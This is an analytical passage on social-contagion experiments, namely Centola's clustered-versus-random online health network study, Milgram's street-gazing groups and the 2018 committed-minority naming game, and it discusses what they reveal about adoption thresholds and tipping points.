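In 2007, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. For *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola created an online health community with 1,528 participants from health-interest websites. Each participant had an anonymous profile and contacts chosen by the experimenter. Some were in clustered networks, where their contacts had contacts in common, and others were in random networks, where they had the same number of contacts but little or no overlap. According to The Journalist's Resource,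 participants could hear of a new health forum only through messages from their contacts.

In the clustered networks, 54 per cent of participants joined the forum, against 38 per cent in the random ones, and HealthDay reports that the behaviour spread four times as fast. Because the experimenter assigned people to networks, differences between the participants are an unlikely explanation. If each contact passed the behaviour on independently, as happens with a cold, it would normally spread faster in the random networks, so the result is good evidence that hearing from several contacts matters.

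Each network started with a single participant promoting the forum, so if everyone else had needed two contacts to join, nobody would have joined in either kind of network. Many participants must have joined after one message, so the experiment is not evidence that people need two. If thresholds were fixed and each person had six contacts, the forum could spread from a tiny seed in the random network only if more than a fifth of people would follow a single contact.

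The figures for individuals are weaker evidence than the comparison between networks. HealthDay reports that 15 per cent of forum members with one friend on the forum returned to it, compared with more than 30 per cent of those with two and more than 40 per cent of those with three. If each friend independently had a 15 per cent chance of bringing someone back, we would expect 28 per cent of members with two friends to return and 39 per cent of those with three. The reported figures are only a little higher, and they describe return visits rather than the decision to join.

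The design also does not separate the effect of a second endorsement from that of a second reminder, because participants received another message for each contact who joined. Centola and Macy's definition of a complex contagion depends on this distinction, since it requires several sources and not merely several exposures. Joining a free forum also takes little effort, and people may want more support before they make a more demanding change.

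A street experiment by Stanley Milgram and colleagues measured individual responses more directly. Groups of different sizes stood looking at the same point, and the researchers counted how many passers-by did the same. Tuzón and colleagues use a curve that others had fitted to these results, in which the chance of joining in rises smoothly with group size. This does not rule out sharp thresholds, because the pooled results would look just as smooth if each passer-by had a fixed threshold but thresholds varied between people.

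The initial steepness of the curve affects how adoption changes across the whole population. In Tuzón and colleagues' model with ten neighbours, adoption can jump if two adopters are more than 2.2 times as persuasive as one. Eckles and colleagues find that this ratio is below five in field studies, so adoption could either jump or change gradually.

In 2018 Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention. Members of ten online groups of 20 to 30 people earned money by choosing the same name for a picture as a partner randomly assigned each round. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began using a different one and stuck to it. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about 25 per cent of the group, and the new one took over when they made up more.

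The confederates correspond to a permanent seed, but because partners change, the experiment tests a mixed population rather than a tree. Each person makes up 3 to 5 per cent of a group, so the experiment locates the tipping point only roughly.

A tipping point of 25 per cent also does not mean that people have a relative threshold of 25 per cent. If everyone except the confederates uses whichever name most of their last k partners used, their threshold is one half. The equation for a permanent seed with one-way influence then gives a critical minority of 17 per cent for k = 5, 24 per cent for k = 11 and 31 per cent for k = 25. When k is small, some people happen to meet enough confederates early on to switch, and they then help to persuade others. To infer thresholds from a group's tipping point, we would also need to know how many past partners each person takes into account.
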